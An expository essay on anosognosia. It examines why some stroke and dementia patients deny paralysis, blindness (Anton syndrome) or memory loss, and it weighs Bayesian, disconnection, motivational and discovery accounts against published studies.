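If patients have trouble rejecting false impressions in general, they should also have it in tasks unrelated to paralysis. Kirsch and colleagues cite earlier work in which patients with denial were overconfident and inflexible when gathering verbal information. Yet many patients accept bad news on other subjects. *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness* (Moro, Pernigo and colleagues, 2011) describes 12 patients with denial, four of whom were fully aware of their problems with functions other than movement.

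The theory can accommodate these four, because failing to reject false impressions does harm only when there is a false impression to reject. A patient who experiences each memory lapse as a lapse has nothing to correct. But if so, asking patients about their other disabilities cannot refute the theory. Tasks like the verbal one, where the experimenter controls the evidence, test it better.

Kirsch and colleagues prefer a Bayesian account, in which the brain combines what it already believes with new evidence and gives more weight to whichever it treats as more reliable. They call this reliability precision. In the simplest case the new belief is a weighted average:

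new belief = (prior precision × prior belief + evidence precision × evidence) ÷ (prior precision + evidence precision)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patient believes from lifelong experience that the left hand's ability is 9 out of 10, and that this belief has a precision of 4. The patient then tries to use the hand and fails, which suggests an ability of 1. If the brain gives that failure a precision of only 1, the new belief is (4 × 9 + 1 × 1) ÷ 5 = 7.4, and the patient still thinks the hand works quite well. If the brain gives it a precision of 16, the new belief is (4 × 9 + 16 × 1) ÷ 20 = 2.6.

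Low precision may explain why a single demonstration changes little, but it does not obviously explain weeks of denial. If each failure is a separate piece of evidence and the patient remembers it, even weak evidence adds up:

| Evidence | Total precision of the evidence | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| One failure with little weight | 1 | 7.4 |
| Three such failures | 3 | 5.6 |
| Sixteen such failures | 16 | 2.6 |
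| One failure with a lot of weight | 16 | 2.6 |

A paralysed person can easily fail at 16 things in a morning. The account can therefore explain lasting denial only if each failure carries almost no weight, or if the patient forgets each one or treats it as a fact about that occasion only. A patient who blames tiredness or a slippery floor is doing the last of these.

Another weakness of the Bayesian account is that nobody can measure the precision directly. If researchers can choose the precisions freely, the formula can produce any belief between 1 and 9 after the first failure. The account is testable only when they set the precision using an independent measure.

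### Admitting a failure without learning from it

Kirsch and colleagues tried to do this, and also to find out whether patients fail to notice their errors or notice them and draw no conclusion. They recruited 26 people from seven London stroke wards. All had a paralysed left side after a first right-hemisphere stroke, less than four months earlier. Eleven denied the paralysis and 15 did not. Each patient faced an object that takes two hands to use, such as a pair of gloves, a knife and fork or a shirt with buttons, and then went through four steps:

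1. The patient rated from 0 to 10 how well they could perform the action in their current state.
2. The patient tried to perform it, for up to a minute.
3. The patient rated how well they had just done it.
4. The patient rated again how well they could do it.

The object was 30 cm to the left of the patient's midline in one round, and a different object was 30 cm to the right in the other. The patients rested for at least 20 minutes between rounds. None of them could perform any of the actions, so the correct rating was always 0.

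Before trying, the patients with denial rated themselves much higher than the aware patients did (P < 0.001), wherever the object lay. After trying, most of them admitted that they had failed, about as readily on the left as on the right. The two sides differed only in the last rating. Most patients raised their rating again for objects on the left, where only three of the eleven kept to what they had observed, but only three raised it for objects on the right. One patient was sure of being able to put on gloves, though not just then, and said that at home "this would be no problem".

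Patients therefore seemed to notice errors on the left side despite their neglect, but the neglect seemed to stop them from applying those errors to the future. This is a problem for any theory in which patients keep denying their paralysis because they never detect the failure. However, it does not show that their comparators worked, because a patient could recognize the failure from a glove still lying on the table after a minute, without any information about what the arm had done.

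The difference between the sides rests on one attempt per side by ten or eleven people, and it only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.040). Patients gave their last rating immediately after the attempt, so it is unclear whether the more realistic judgements on the right lasted even until the evening. They also began each round with the same inflated ratings on both sides, so neglect can be only part of the explanation.

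Kirsch and colleagues tested the Bayesian account by comparing two versions of the weighted average. One took the precisions from the patients' confidence ratings. The other took them from scores on neglect tests, so that more neglect meant less weight for the failure. For objects on the left, the version based on neglect scores came closer to the patients' final ratings (P = 0.008). The researchers had expected this because they think the brain estimates precision in a way the person cannot report. But each patient had only one neglect score, so the formula gives a failure the same weight on both sides and cannot by itself produce the difference between left and right that the experiment found.

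### Damage outside the motor system

The largest study of brain scans in these patients also suggests that monitoring movement is only part of the problem. In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (2019), Valentina Pacella and colleagues compared 95 right-hemisphere stroke patients who denied their paralysis with 79 who did not. They mapped the damaged areas and estimated from each lesion which of the brain's long-distance connections the stroke had cut. They adjusted for lesion size, time since the stroke, arm weakness, neglect and memory span.

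Denial went with disconnection in three systems:

- The premotor loop connects the striatum, deep in the brain, with frontal areas that prepare movements. Losing it could impair the monitoring of movement and learning from failed actions.
- The limbic system includes the hippocampus and amygdala. Pacella and colleagues link its disconnection to patients' trouble with general questions, such as why they are in hospital.
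- The ventral attention network connects the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes with the lower part of the frontal lobe. It helps people to notice what matters, including signs of their own paralysis.

Damage to the insula, the temporal pole and the striatum was also associated with denial, but the disconnections predicted it better, and damage and disconnections together predicted it best.

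These results allow a role for the premotor damage that Berti and colleagues found, but they make a purely motor account hard to defend. A fault in the premotor loop might explain why a patient claims that the leg has just moved, but it doesn't obviously explain why the same patient, after weeks in a wheelchair, claims that they can walk as they always have.

Pacella and colleagues conclude that awareness of movement needs all three systems to work together. Their data support a weaker claim, because a statistical model that includes every system could predict denial best even if some patients had damage mainly in one system and others mainly in another. The researchers also inferred the disconnections from the position of the lesions, mostly on CT scans, and did not measure the fibres in the patients themselves.

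Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020) used a similar method in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, with 28 published cases of denial and 35 stroke patients who had weakness without denial. No single region was damaged more often in the patients with denial, but these patients had more disconnection around the insula, the prefrontal cortex and the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. One of the affected tracts was the part of the attention network that Pacella and colleagues had identified. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because neglect was present in 22 of the 28 patients with denial and 12 of the 35 without it, and Monai and colleagues could not adjust for the difference. They also had to trace the lesions from journal images, some of which showed a single slice of the brain.

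### Knowledge that patients do not put into words

Implicit awareness is behaviour that takes account of a deficit the person denies in words. To look for it, Moro and colleagues asked their 12 patients to pick up large objects, including a basin, an umbrella and a tray with six glasses, and hold them level. A person using both hands takes the right end with the right hand, but a person using only the right hand has to take the middle. The patients said they would use both hands.

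The researchers measured where the right hand gripped each object, with 0% for the right end and 50% for the middle. Five patients averaged between 25% and 40%, which counted as implicit awareness, though one only just reached the 25% cut-off. Two patients gripped the extreme right end every time, as if the left hand would take the other end. The remaining five moved their grip towards the middle mainly for the two longest objects, the umbrella and a wooden rod. Neglect does not explain the grip at the right end, because five patients with neglect but no denial all gripped near the middle.

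Each patient lifted each object four times, so a central grip may show only that the motor system had adapted to lifting with one hand. People can adjust their grip on a tray that tips without working out why it tips. Such an adaptation would still register the paralysis in some way, but that is much less than secretly knowing about it.

Moro and colleagues also looked for emergent awareness, in which patients acknowledge the problem only when they try to act. The patients attempted five two-handed actions, such as tying a knot and dealing cards. They scored 3 points for an action if they realised the difficulty when asked to do it, 2 if they realised during the attempt, 1 if they realised after failing, and 0 if they never did. Three patients, with totals of 8, 9 and 14 out of 15, counted as having emergent awareness. That count is poor evidence of how common it is, because the cut-off was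 the top quarter of the group's own scores, which will always include about three of 12 patients. The other nine scored between 1 and 7, so each of them acknowledged difficulty at least once.

None of the three patients with emergent awareness was among the five with implicit awareness. The two who always gripped the objects at the right end had the two highest scores when they tried to act. Across the group, patients who did better on one task tended to do worse on the other (r = −0.68). Information about the paralysis therefore seems able to affect how patients control the hand without affecting what they say, or the reverse, so implicit awareness does not look like a weak, early form of spoken awareness.

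Fotopoulou and colleagues used reaction times instead in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010). They asked 14 paralysed patients, seven of whom denied the paralysis, to complete sentences without using the obvious ending. Sentences about disability slowed those who denied it more than other unpleasant sentences did, and this difference was larger than in the aware patients. But when the patients in denial rated the same sentences, they said the ones about disability did not apply to them. Six of the seven showed this pattern individually.

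The delay shows that the topic had some special significance for these patients, but they may not have believed they were paralysed. A subject that doctors and relatives keep raising might also become distracting to someone who thinks those people are wrong. In a King's College London announcement, Fotopoulou suggests that patients do have memories and emotions related to the paralysis, but that damage to the front of the insula keeps them from building these into a stable awareness of themselves.

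The wording of a question can also change how accurately patients judge their paralysis. *Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (2022) describes two experiments with 17 patients who denied their paralysis and 17 who did not. In the first, the patients with denial judged their own paralysis more accurately when the question was worded from a third-person perspective rather than their own. In the second, which asked about another patient's abilities, the perspective made no difference. The patients with denial tended to be less accurate than the others in that experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

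One reading is that patients know about the paralysis but cannot access that knowledge from their own point of view. A less dramatic one is that they can repeat the doctors' opinion without sharing it, just as most people can say what a critic thinks of them. Patients also seem to vary in this respect. In the earlier interviews by Moro and colleagues, 11 patients judged both themselves and another paralysed patient sitting in front of them. Four were wrong only about themselves, while seven also misjudged the other person.

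### The case for motivated denial

If patients deny their paralysis because they cannot bear it, we would expect them to have hidden knowledge of it, since they must register the paralysis before they can defend themselves against it. Hidden knowledge is therefore the best argument for the theory of Weinstein and Kahn, who held that everyone has some motive to deny illness. Weinstein and Kahn also asked relatives and close associates what the patients had been like before the illness, as Formica, De Salvo and colleagues (2022) recount in *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*. The patients who denied their disability had more often coped with earlier trouble by denying it. If the cause were simply a damaged comparator, their earlier temperament should not matter.

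Clinical observations also support the theory. Some patients who otherwise consistently denied their paralysis briefly became aware of it, and depressed, when a psychotherapist explored themes of loss with them. Motive could also explain why the third-person question helps, if it is less painful to describe how somebody else sees one's arm.

The evidence from relatives is weaker than it sounds, because relatives described the patients' earlier character after the illness had begun. Someone who has just heard a paralysed father insist that he can walk may easily remember other things he refused to admit.

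*The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes a more direct test of whether emotion affects denial. The main experiment included eight patients with denial and eight without, one of whom the researchers later excluded because of an extreme score. The patients completed sentences aloud. The experimenter praised them during an easy part of the task and told them they were doing badly during a difficult part, in which the endings had to make no sense. Before and after each part, the patients answered seven questions about their paralysis, which gave a score from 0 (fully aware) to 7 (fully unaware).

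After the criticism, the patients with denial improved by an estimated 2.55 points and the others by 0.75. Praise produced no such improvement. One woman had insisted that she could raise her left arm and clap. After criticism that concerned only her performance on a word task, she said that the arm felt weak and that she did not think she could move it.

Because the praise had always come first, the researchers reversed the order for two more patients with denial. Both improved after the criticism, by 5 and 3.5 points. But one to three days after the experiment, the patients' awareness was no better than before it.

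The results show that emotion can affect what patients say about their paralysis, but they do not favour motivated denial in particular. A supporter of that theory could say that the bad mood broke through the defence, but could also have explained an increase in denial after the criticism by saying that patients needed more protection. Either outcome would therefore give the theory little support. If denial exists to keep bad feelings away, it is also odd that patients became more realistic when they felt worse. The criticism lowered mood by a similar amount in both groups, so the patients with denial could still feel bad.

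The researchers suggest instead that damage to the insula and striatum weakens the bodily and emotional signals that would normally mark the paralysis as important, and that unpleasant feedback from another person partly makes up for this. A simpler possibility is that people who have just been told they are wrong become more cautious in all their answers. The researchers checked whether criticism also changed awareness of neglect in only three patients, one of whom denied her paralysis. Her awareness of her neglect did not change, but one patient is not enough to rule out general caution.

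Motive may still affect how strongly a patient resists the evidence. In a 2026 review, Hulbig describes a model in which a failed comparator causes the unawareness and emotional factors may then modify it. This model gives motive a smaller role than Weinstein and Kahn did.

### What restores awareness, and for how long

Even temporary denial can have lasting consequences. Patients often refuse treatment or take no part in it, stay in hospital longer and are less likely to return to independent living, according to *another perspective on anosognosia* (2014), a post on the blog Imperfect Cognitions. In the same year, Besharati and colleagues wrote that no evidence-based treatment existed for anosognosia.

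The simplest approach is to let patients try and fail safely. D'Imperio, Bulgarelli and colleagues tested this in *Modulating anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2017) with eight patients who denied their paralysis and eight who did not. The patients judged their ability to perform 20 actions that their hemiplegia made impossible, in an interview, just before trying, while trying and after failing. Half the actions were potentially dangerous, such as moving from a wheelchair to a bed or cutting their nails with scissors, and the researchers stopped the patients before they could hurt themselves.

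Patients who denied their paralysis became more aware of it while trying to perform an action, and more so when the action was dangerous. Danger may help because it makes a failure harder to dismiss as unimportant, which would fit the view that denial results from a fault in the attention network. The effect of danger is harder to reconcile with the view that denial is a psychological defence, since a frightening situation should give the patient more to defend against.

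In 2009 Fotopoulou and colleagues reported a far more dramatic recovery. A woman with severe denial watched a video of herself, immediately acknowledged her paralysis, and never denied it again. Denial often fades within days, but a change during the replay is unlikely to be a coincidence.

She had already seen her paralysed arm on her right side, where neglect should not have hidden it, and this had made no difference. Feedback on the patient's right, which Kirsch and colleagues suggest might work best, would therefore not have been enough for her. Unlike that earlier look, the video showed her from the outside, as another person would see her, and after the attempt was over. Either difference could have helped. A patient watching a replay is not trying to move the arm, so there is no new prediction of movement to override what she sees. The results with the rubber hand fit this explanation.

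In 2015 researchers reported using adapted versions of the procedure with two more patients who had severe denial, one of whom watched recordings over several sessions. Both studies reported better awareness. These three cases show that video can work, but not how often it would work or how many patients would explain the recording away, as some do with a failed attempt to clap.

Cold water in the left ear has a much shorter effect. It stimulates the organs of balance and temporarily reduces neglect, which is why the researchers who asked patients to picture the map of France used it. Since the 1980s, neurologists have also described patients who acknowledged their paralysis during or soon after the treatment and denied it again once the effect wore off. Each report covers only one or a few patients, so the reports give no useful estimate of how often the treatment works.

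Cold water in the ear may help by drawing attention to the left side, which would fit the link Kirsch and colleagues found between neglect and learning from failure. Whatever the mechanism, these patients briefly recognised their paralysis, so the stroke cannot have destroyed everything they needed to recognise it. Their temporary recovery is also difficult to explain by motive alone, because the water does not make paralysis easier to bear.

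## Denial of blindness

Patients who deny that they are blind have lost the sense they would use to check, whereas patients who deny a paralysis can usually look at the motionless arm, even if looking does not convince them.

Most people who deny their blindness have cortical blindness, in which the eyes and optic nerves still work but damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain has destroyed sight. Doctors can recognise it at the bedside because the pupils still shrink in bright light, a reflex that does not pass through the cortex, but the patient does not blink when a hand moves suddenly towards the face. When a patient denies cortical blindness, neurologists call the condition Anton syndrome.

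### Patients who say they can see

*Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a man of 61 who came to hospital with a headache and vomiting. He had old damage at the back left of his brain, and a scan showed a new haemorrhage about 6.5 cm across at the back right. He could not identify objects by sight but recognised them by touch. The next day he became drowsy and lost the use of his left side, and surgeons removed part of the clot.

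On the fifth day the patient could give his name, the hospital and the month, and follow simple commands. He did not blink at a threat or turn his eyes towards the examiner, yet he said that he could see. When the examiner showed him a pair of scissors, he said he saw a white coat, a reasonable guess in a hospital. Another time he gave the wrong name for a watch and, when corrected, insisted that he had named it correctly.

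About a month after admission, he could identify objects close to his face, and by then he acknowledged that his sight was poor. He still had tunnel vision more than two years later. Ferreira and colleagues had no record of a formal test for delirium, so confusion may explain some of his answers.

*Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes* (McGlynn and Schacter, 1989) retells the case of a 30-year-old soldier whom Bychowski described in 1920. A bullet through the back of the head had left him completely blind, but he claimed to read the newspapers. When asked what was in them, he always answered, "As always, about the war." When Bychowski asked him to read aloud, he said that he was not in the mood, had a headache, found the room too dark, or wanted a pair of glasses, which he had never needed before. He blamed the dark when he walked into things. Under pressure he would sometimes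 admit quietly that he saw badly, but at the next question he went back to excuses. Bychowski noticed nothing wrong with his intellect, memory or attention, which makes confusion a less likely explanation for his denial.

Awareness usually comes back slowly, over days or weeks. But in 1942 Raney and Nielsen described a woman who denied her blindness for a year and then suddenly exclaimed, "My God, I am blind!"

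### What 72 published cases allow

Atallah, Badary and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Anton Syndrome*, searched the literature and found 72 patients in 64 studies. The patients were aged 6 to 96, and strokes had caused about 40% of the cases. The researchers included only papers in English, which excluded the German ones in which Anton and others first described the condition, but a complete count would still be small.

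The label is applied loosely. The review records unawareness of blindness in only 65 of the 72 patients (90.3%), although the definition requires it in all of them.

A larger problem is that the published cases are a biased sample. Doctors write up blind patients who claim to see a white coat, but seldom those who wake up blind and say so. If half the published patients had memory problems, that would mean little without knowing how common such problems are among cortically blind people who are aware of their blindness. There is no good figure for that. Published cases therefore cannot establish what usually causes the denial. But one carefully examined patient can disprove a claim that a particular kind of damage is always necessary, and most progress on Anton syndrome has come from such exceptions.

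### No input, and so no error

The oldest explanation of denied paralysis, lost input, can also be applied to denied blindness. If the monitor gets its evidence from the visual cortex, it gets none once that cortex is gone. If so, everyone who loses the visual cortex on both sides should be unaware of being blind. TN, the man with blindsight who walks with a stick, lost his on both sides and clearly knows he is blind.

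In *When visual metacognition fails*, Michel, Gao and colleagues propose that noticing a loss of sight requires a comparator like the one for movement, but one that compares visual input with an expectation of normal sight. The brain areas that process sight may also help to produce that expectation, much as they help people to imagine or remember a scene. A stroke that destroys these areas could therefore remove both the input and the expectation, leaving no mismatch to detect.

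This leads to the odd prediction that people should notice a partial loss of sight more easily than a complete one, because the surviving cortex can still produce an expectation. Several patients did become aware of their blindness just as some of their sight returned, and the man who had reported the white coat became aware of his at roughly the same stage. But after a stroke, the swelling goes down and the mind clears during the same weeks in which sight improves, and either change could also restore awareness.

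That difficulty does not arise with a patient whom Stengel and Steele described in 1946, because his two sides can be compared. He was completely blind on his right side but denied any defect there, even after a demonstration. He had some sight on his left side and occasionally admitted that it was impaired. However, his blindness came from frontal lobe tumours that had damaged his optic nerves, so his visual cortex should still have been able to produce expectations. The case therefore fits the prediction but does not support the mechanism behind it.

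### Vision cut off from speech

The autopsy of Anton's blind patient, a 56-year-old woman, showed damage on both sides of the brain. Anton thought the damage had caused her denial by destroying the fibres that connect the occipital lobes, which contain the visual cortex, to the rest of the cortex. Later theorists narrowed this to a break between vision and language, which would mean that patients answer questions about sight without any visual information reaching the speech areas.

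That could explain the invented descriptions. But if only speech were disconnected from vision, the rest of the brain should still register the blindness, and patients should feel their way along walls while claiming to see. Some walk into objects instead. Michel and colleagues add that patients cannot communicate the deficit without words either.

A wider disconnection, between vision and everything that forms beliefs, would not face this objection. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* favours a similar explanation and suggests that the usual cause is injury to the white matter of the parietal lobes. A bedside examination probably could not distinguish such a disconnection from a monitor that receives no input, because in both cases the patient gets no signal that vision has failed.

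### Mental images taken for sight

*Imagery without perception* (Goldenberg, Müllbacher and Nowak, 1995) describes a woman who denied being blind after strokes on both sides of her brain had left her completely unable to see. When the examiner held up a comb, she described a small exercise book. When the examiner asked whether the image could come from memory, with no exercise book there at all, she answered that she did see one.

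Goldenberg and colleagues could often trace what she claimed to see to something she had heard or touched. They suggest that she turned sounds and sensations into mental pictures and mistook the pictures for sight. This explanation requires that she could form such pictures, and her correct answers to questions about the shapes of letters and the shapes and colours of objects showed that she could. Michel and colleagues quote an earlier account that fits this explanation, of a blind patient who believed he saw a match when he heard somebody strike it or felt its warmth.

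The woman could picture things even though a brain scan showed that her primary visual cortex was almost completely destroyed, with only small remnants on the left. *Cortical blindness and visual imagery* (1995) reports three cortically blind patients and concludes that imagery from memory does not need the primary visual cortex. But Goldenberg and colleagues think that some parts of it may have to survive.

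Many patients who deny their blindness never describe things that are not there, although they should if images cause the denial. One man could not say how many fingers a doctor was holding up and would not guess. When the doctor reminded him that he had claimed to see well, he raised his voice and said that he could see well.

Images are not enough to cause denial of blindness either. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have damaged sight and elaborate hallucinations but, as EyeWiki's *Anton Syndrome* notes, they know that their sight is impaired. Goldenberg's patient must therefore also have been unable to distinguish images her brain produced from images that came through her eyes. This inability explains more of her denial than the images do. It may be common among patients who give detailed descriptions, but it cannot account for the man who refused to guess.

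### Patients who cannot retain the news

In 1907 Redlich and Bonvicini described a 21-year-old man with a brain tumour who was disoriented and had lost much of his memory. With patience, they could get him to realise that his eyes were bad and then to admit that he was blind, but he immediately forgot and claimed to be perfectly healthy.

He could reach the right conclusion but could not retain it, which is enough to explain his denial without a special fault in a monitor for vision. Redlich and Dorsey found something similar in 1945. All six of their patients had at least some intellectual decline, and in general they were disoriented, forgetful and prone to confabulation.

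If memory loss were the whole cause, patients should relapse each time they forget, and awareness should last only once memory has recovered. Michel and colleagues point out that most patients instead learn slowly that they are blind and do not clearly go back to denying it. Bychowski's soldier is also hard to explain by memory loss, because he kept returning to his excuses although his memory seemed normal. However, that judgment, made in 1920, rested on a doctor's impression rather than the standard memory tests used now. Redlich and Dorsey themselves did not think that intellectual decline was enough to explain the denial.

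### Levine's account: blindness has to be discovered

The neurologist David Levine argued in 1990 that losing a sense produces no sensation of loss, so people who go blind have to infer their blindness from what goes wrong afterwards. This is the discovery theory applied to sight. Levine therefore thought it was a mistake to look for something that stops patients from noticing they are blind, as most of these explanations do.

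Denial of blindness seems implausible at first because most people imagine blindness as darkness. People need a working visual system to experience darkness, as they do when they close their eyes. They have no sight behind their heads, yet they don't see blackness there, and it takes some thought even to notice the absence.

The normal blind spot shows that missing sight need not feel like anything. Each eye has a patch in which it sees nothing, because there are no light-sensitive cells where the optic nerve leaves the eye. To find the patch in the right eye, a person can close the left eye, stare at a cross on a wall 50 cm away, and have somebody move a small dot to the right of the cross. The dot disappears about 13 cm from the cross. Without such a test, people can go through life without suspecting the gap. The blind spot does not show that a sudden loss of sight would go unnoticed,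 however, because the brain fills in the patch from its surroundings and nobody ever had sight there to lose.

On Levine's account, a person who has just gone blind has to get through something like the following steps:

1. Things go wrong. A hand misses the cup, or a shin hits a chair.
2. The person blames their own sight, and not a dark room or somebody who moved the chair.
3. The person remembers enough of these failures to conclude "I am blind", and gives up the belief that their eyes are fine.

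The patients in several old cases seem to have stopped at the second step. The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote of a woman called Harpaste who suddenly went blind, did not know it, and kept asking her attendant to move her because her rooms were too dark. One of von Monakow's patients often thought he was in a dark hall. Both had noticed that they were not seeing things, but they got the cause wrong. Some evidence of the failure had therefore reached them, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the monitor registers no error. The young man with the tumour completed all three steps but did not retain the result.

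### Half of the visual field

Total blindness is a poor test of this account because the failures come so quickly. Someone who suddenly cannot say who is in the room may infer the blindness within seconds, and an observer could not tell that inference from feeling the blindness directly.

Hemianopia, blindness in one half of the visual field, is a better test of whether people have to discover a loss of sight. It usually follows damage to the visual cortex on one side, and it causes fewer failures because turning the head or eyes brings the missing half into view. If people do have to discover the loss, many should miss hemianopia, and most should accept it when shown the evidence.

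*Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss*, a systematic review, reports that 62% of the patients Celesia and colleagues studied were unaware of their hemianopia. Celesia and colleagues thought that most of these patients had simply failed to discover it, and that severe neglect or general mental impairment was only occasionally responsible. Many patients accept the loss once a clinician maps their visual field, but some remain unaware for months despite demonstrations.

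Baier and colleagues found that 19% of patients were unaware of their vision loss, while the highest figure Michel and colleagues cite is 88%. Timing may explain some of the variation, since Celesia's group tested people within a day of the stroke and Baier's within a week, when they had had more time to discover the loss. The rate also depends on what researchers ask. In a study of 479 patients by Rowe and colleagues, 16% did not complain of losing part of their visual field, but a person can know about a problem without complaining of it.

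Levine's account and the one Michel and colleagues propose seem to make opposite predictions. On Levine's account, failures reveal blindness, so a total loss should be easier to notice than the loss of one half of the visual field. Michel and colleagues propose that surviving cortex has to supply the expectation, which should make a partial loss easier to notice. Unawareness appears to be far more common in hemianopia than in total cortical blindness, which favours Levine's account. But hemianopia can also count as a complete loss within one half of the field, and the cortex that would produce the expectation for that half is gone, so this comparison cannot decide between the accounts. A better one would be between patients with degraded sight in one region and patients with no sight there, matched for the size of the region and the frequency of mistakes.

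### Why most cortically blind people find out

A totally blind person fails at something almost every minute, so Levine's account predicts that nearly everyone with cortical blindness will soon discover it. Most apparently do, since *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* calls the denial a rare complication. To explain the patients who go on denying their blindness, the account must therefore include further damage that keeps them from noticing, interpreting or remembering their failures. This makes it similar to the two-factor theory of denied paralysis, except that the first factor could be an old belief that nothing has corrected rather than a false impression.

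The same paper describes a man whose first stroke, in both occipital lobes, left him able only to tell light from dark. He did not deny this loss. Five years later, at 57, he had another stroke in the same lobes and developed Anton syndrome. The second stroke may have damaged something he had used to recognise his blindness the first time. Alternatively, the faint light he still saw after the first stroke may have made the loss obvious.

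Most proposals place the extra damage in the right hemisphere. Barojas-Alvarez, Longoria-Ibarrola and colleagues (2021), in *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia*, suggest that the syndrome may require damage to the right frontal and parietal lobes as well as to both occipital lobes. This is consistent with the case of the man who saw a white coat, whose haemorrhage extended into the right parietal lobe.

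*The "Altitudinal Anton's Syndrome"* (Carota, Bianchini and colleagues, 2013) discusses a more surprising combination, right-hemisphere damage with blindsight, in a man of 69 who was blind in the upper half of his visual field and flatly denied it. He responded faster to a stimulus in the lower half when an identical one appeared in the blind half, so his brain was still processing some visual information from there. Perhaps that information gave him a vague impression of seeing. But TN also has blindsight and does not deny his blindness, so blindsight alone cannot be enough to cause denial.

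Memory loss is another possible explanation. The arteries that supply the visual cortex also supply part of the hippocampus, so one blockage can both blind a person and stop them remembering the accidents that result. A more general fault in judgement is also possible. Patients unaware of their hemianopia were overconfident when solving riddles, compared with patients who knew about theirs. Michel and colleagues note that these patients may have been overconfident before the stroke, in which case part of the explanation would be temperament rather than brain damage.

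### Blindness from damaged eyes

People who suddenly lose their sight through injury to the eyes usually know it. The natural explanation is that their intact visual cortex still predicts visual input that no longer arrives, so they experience darkness or notice the change. The contrast with people who deny their blindness after damage to the visual cortex suggests that the brain monitors sight using evidence from the cortex, not directly from the eyes.

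Other differences could also explain this contrast. An injury to the eyes need not affect the brain, whereas a stroke that destroys the visual cortex on both sides often impairs memory or attention, or damages the parietal lobes. A person with injured eyes might discover the blindness faster simply because their brain is undamaged.

*Generalized anosognosia, anosodiaphoria, and visual hallucinations with bilateral enucleation* (Rodríguez, Azariah and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who had lost both eyes and had severe damage to both frontal lobes, but no injury to the occipital lobes. The patient was unaware of the blindness and confabulated. Denial of blindness therefore does not require a damaged visual cortex. It does not always require blindsight either, since no visual signal could reach this patient's brain. However, the patient's unawareness was not complete, because the patient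 was also convinced that vision would return, which seems to imply that it had gone.

Frontal damage is not always present. In 1946 Sandifer reported two young children with tumours of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and wasted optic nerves. They were totally blind but did not admit it, and they showed no sign of confusion or intellectual impairment. He attributed this to immaturity and the vivid imagery of childhood.

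People also don't always notice damage to the eyes when it comes on slowly. Age-related macular degeneration destroys the centre of the retina, usually over years. In one study of 153 people with the disease, 56% were unaware of blind areas that affected both eyes, some of them as wide as a hand at arm's length. Their visual cortex was presumably healthy. Michel and colleagues suggest that people's expectation of normal sight changes along with their sight, so the two never differ by much on any given day. The speed of the loss may therefore affect awareness as much as the location of the damage.

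A fair comparison would be between people suddenly blinded by eye damage and people who suddenly lost the primary visual cortex with little other injury. TN comes fairly close to the second group. His first stroke also affected his speech and movement, but those problems soon eased, and he showed no sign of neglect after the second. He knows that he is blind, so a person can learn this without a primary visual cortex. But *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction* describes him with his stick seven and a half years after the strokes, by which time he could have learned that he was blind by bumping into furniture.

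## Unawareness of memory loss

People with a failing memory have to rely on that memory to recognize the problem. Someone who misses an appointment and then forgets having missed it cannot use the lapse as evidence that their memory is failing. A blind person who keeps bumping into furniture can work out that they are blind, but only if they remember the bumps.

Amnesia is a severe difficulty in forming new memories that leaves intelligence largely intact. People with Korsakoff syndrome, which results from long-term alcohol abuse and poor nutrition, are often unaware of their amnesia. When Korsakoff described the syndrome in 1889, he mentioned a patient who was surprised to have forgotten seeing the examiner moments earlier but was unconcerned because, the patient said, his memory had always been poor. Unawareness is also common in Alzheimer's disease, though *Pathological correlates of impaired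 self-awareness of memory function in Alzheimer's disease* gives estimates ranging from 20% to 80% of patients.

### Noticing every lapse and keeping none

Suppose a woman could once remember nine out of ten new names and can now remember only three. At every party she meets ten people, notices that she has lost seven of the names, and revises her opinion of her memory by a tenth of the gap:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (names remembered − old estimate)

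With these invented numbers, her estimate falls from 9 to 9 + 0.1 × (3 − 9) = 8.4 after the first party. Her later estimates depend on how much of each revision she retains.

| Parties | Retains every revision | Retains a tenth of each | Retains nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 9 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 8.4 | 9 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 9 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 9 |

If she retains nothing, her rating of her own memory drops to 8.4 at every party and returns to 9 by breakfast. She notices each failure as it happens, so a doctor would find her more aware of her memory loss at the party than the next morning.

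A patient who retains even a little of what she learns from each memory lapse will eventually come close to an accurate view of her memory, because the lapses keep happening. Forgetting can therefore explain years of unawareness only if she forgets almost every change to her opinion of her memory, or if something else keeps that opinion from changing.

### Three ways to measure awareness of memory

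The most common measure of unawareness compares patients' answers with those of someone who knows them well. Vannini, Hanseeuw and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory of Unawareness of Memory Decline*, used a 15-item questionnaire about everyday problems such as forgetting names. Participants and their partners scored each item from 0 to 3, and the researchers subtracted the partner's total from the participant's. The 59 participants with cognitive impairment averaged 23.7 and their partners averaged 32.1, a difference of −8.4.

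People with a negative gap may still have noticed some memory loss. These 59 people complained much more than unimpaired carriers of the same gene variant, who averaged 13.6. *Modulating the default mode network with deep TMS* uses "anosognosia" only for a marked and persistent lack of awareness, and treats smaller gaps as a matter of degree.

The healthy people in the study reported 3.9 points more trouble than their partners did, presumably because partners don't see every lost word or forgotten errand. A gap of zero is therefore not quite normal either. Partners can also be mistaken. In 1974 Romano described the families of 13 people with severe head injuries, and most of the families insisted that the patient had not changed. If an unaware patient had such a family, their reports would agree and the patient would seem to have perfect insight.

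Researchers can avoid relying on relatives by asking patients to predict their score on a memory test. In 1986 Schacter and three colleagues gave people with Alzheimer's disease a list of words to learn, and the patients greatly overestimated how many they would recall. But a good prediction also requires knowing how hard the test is. A man who always guesses seven words out of ten looks accurate while he can recall seven, but severely unaware once he can recall only two, even though his guess has not changed.

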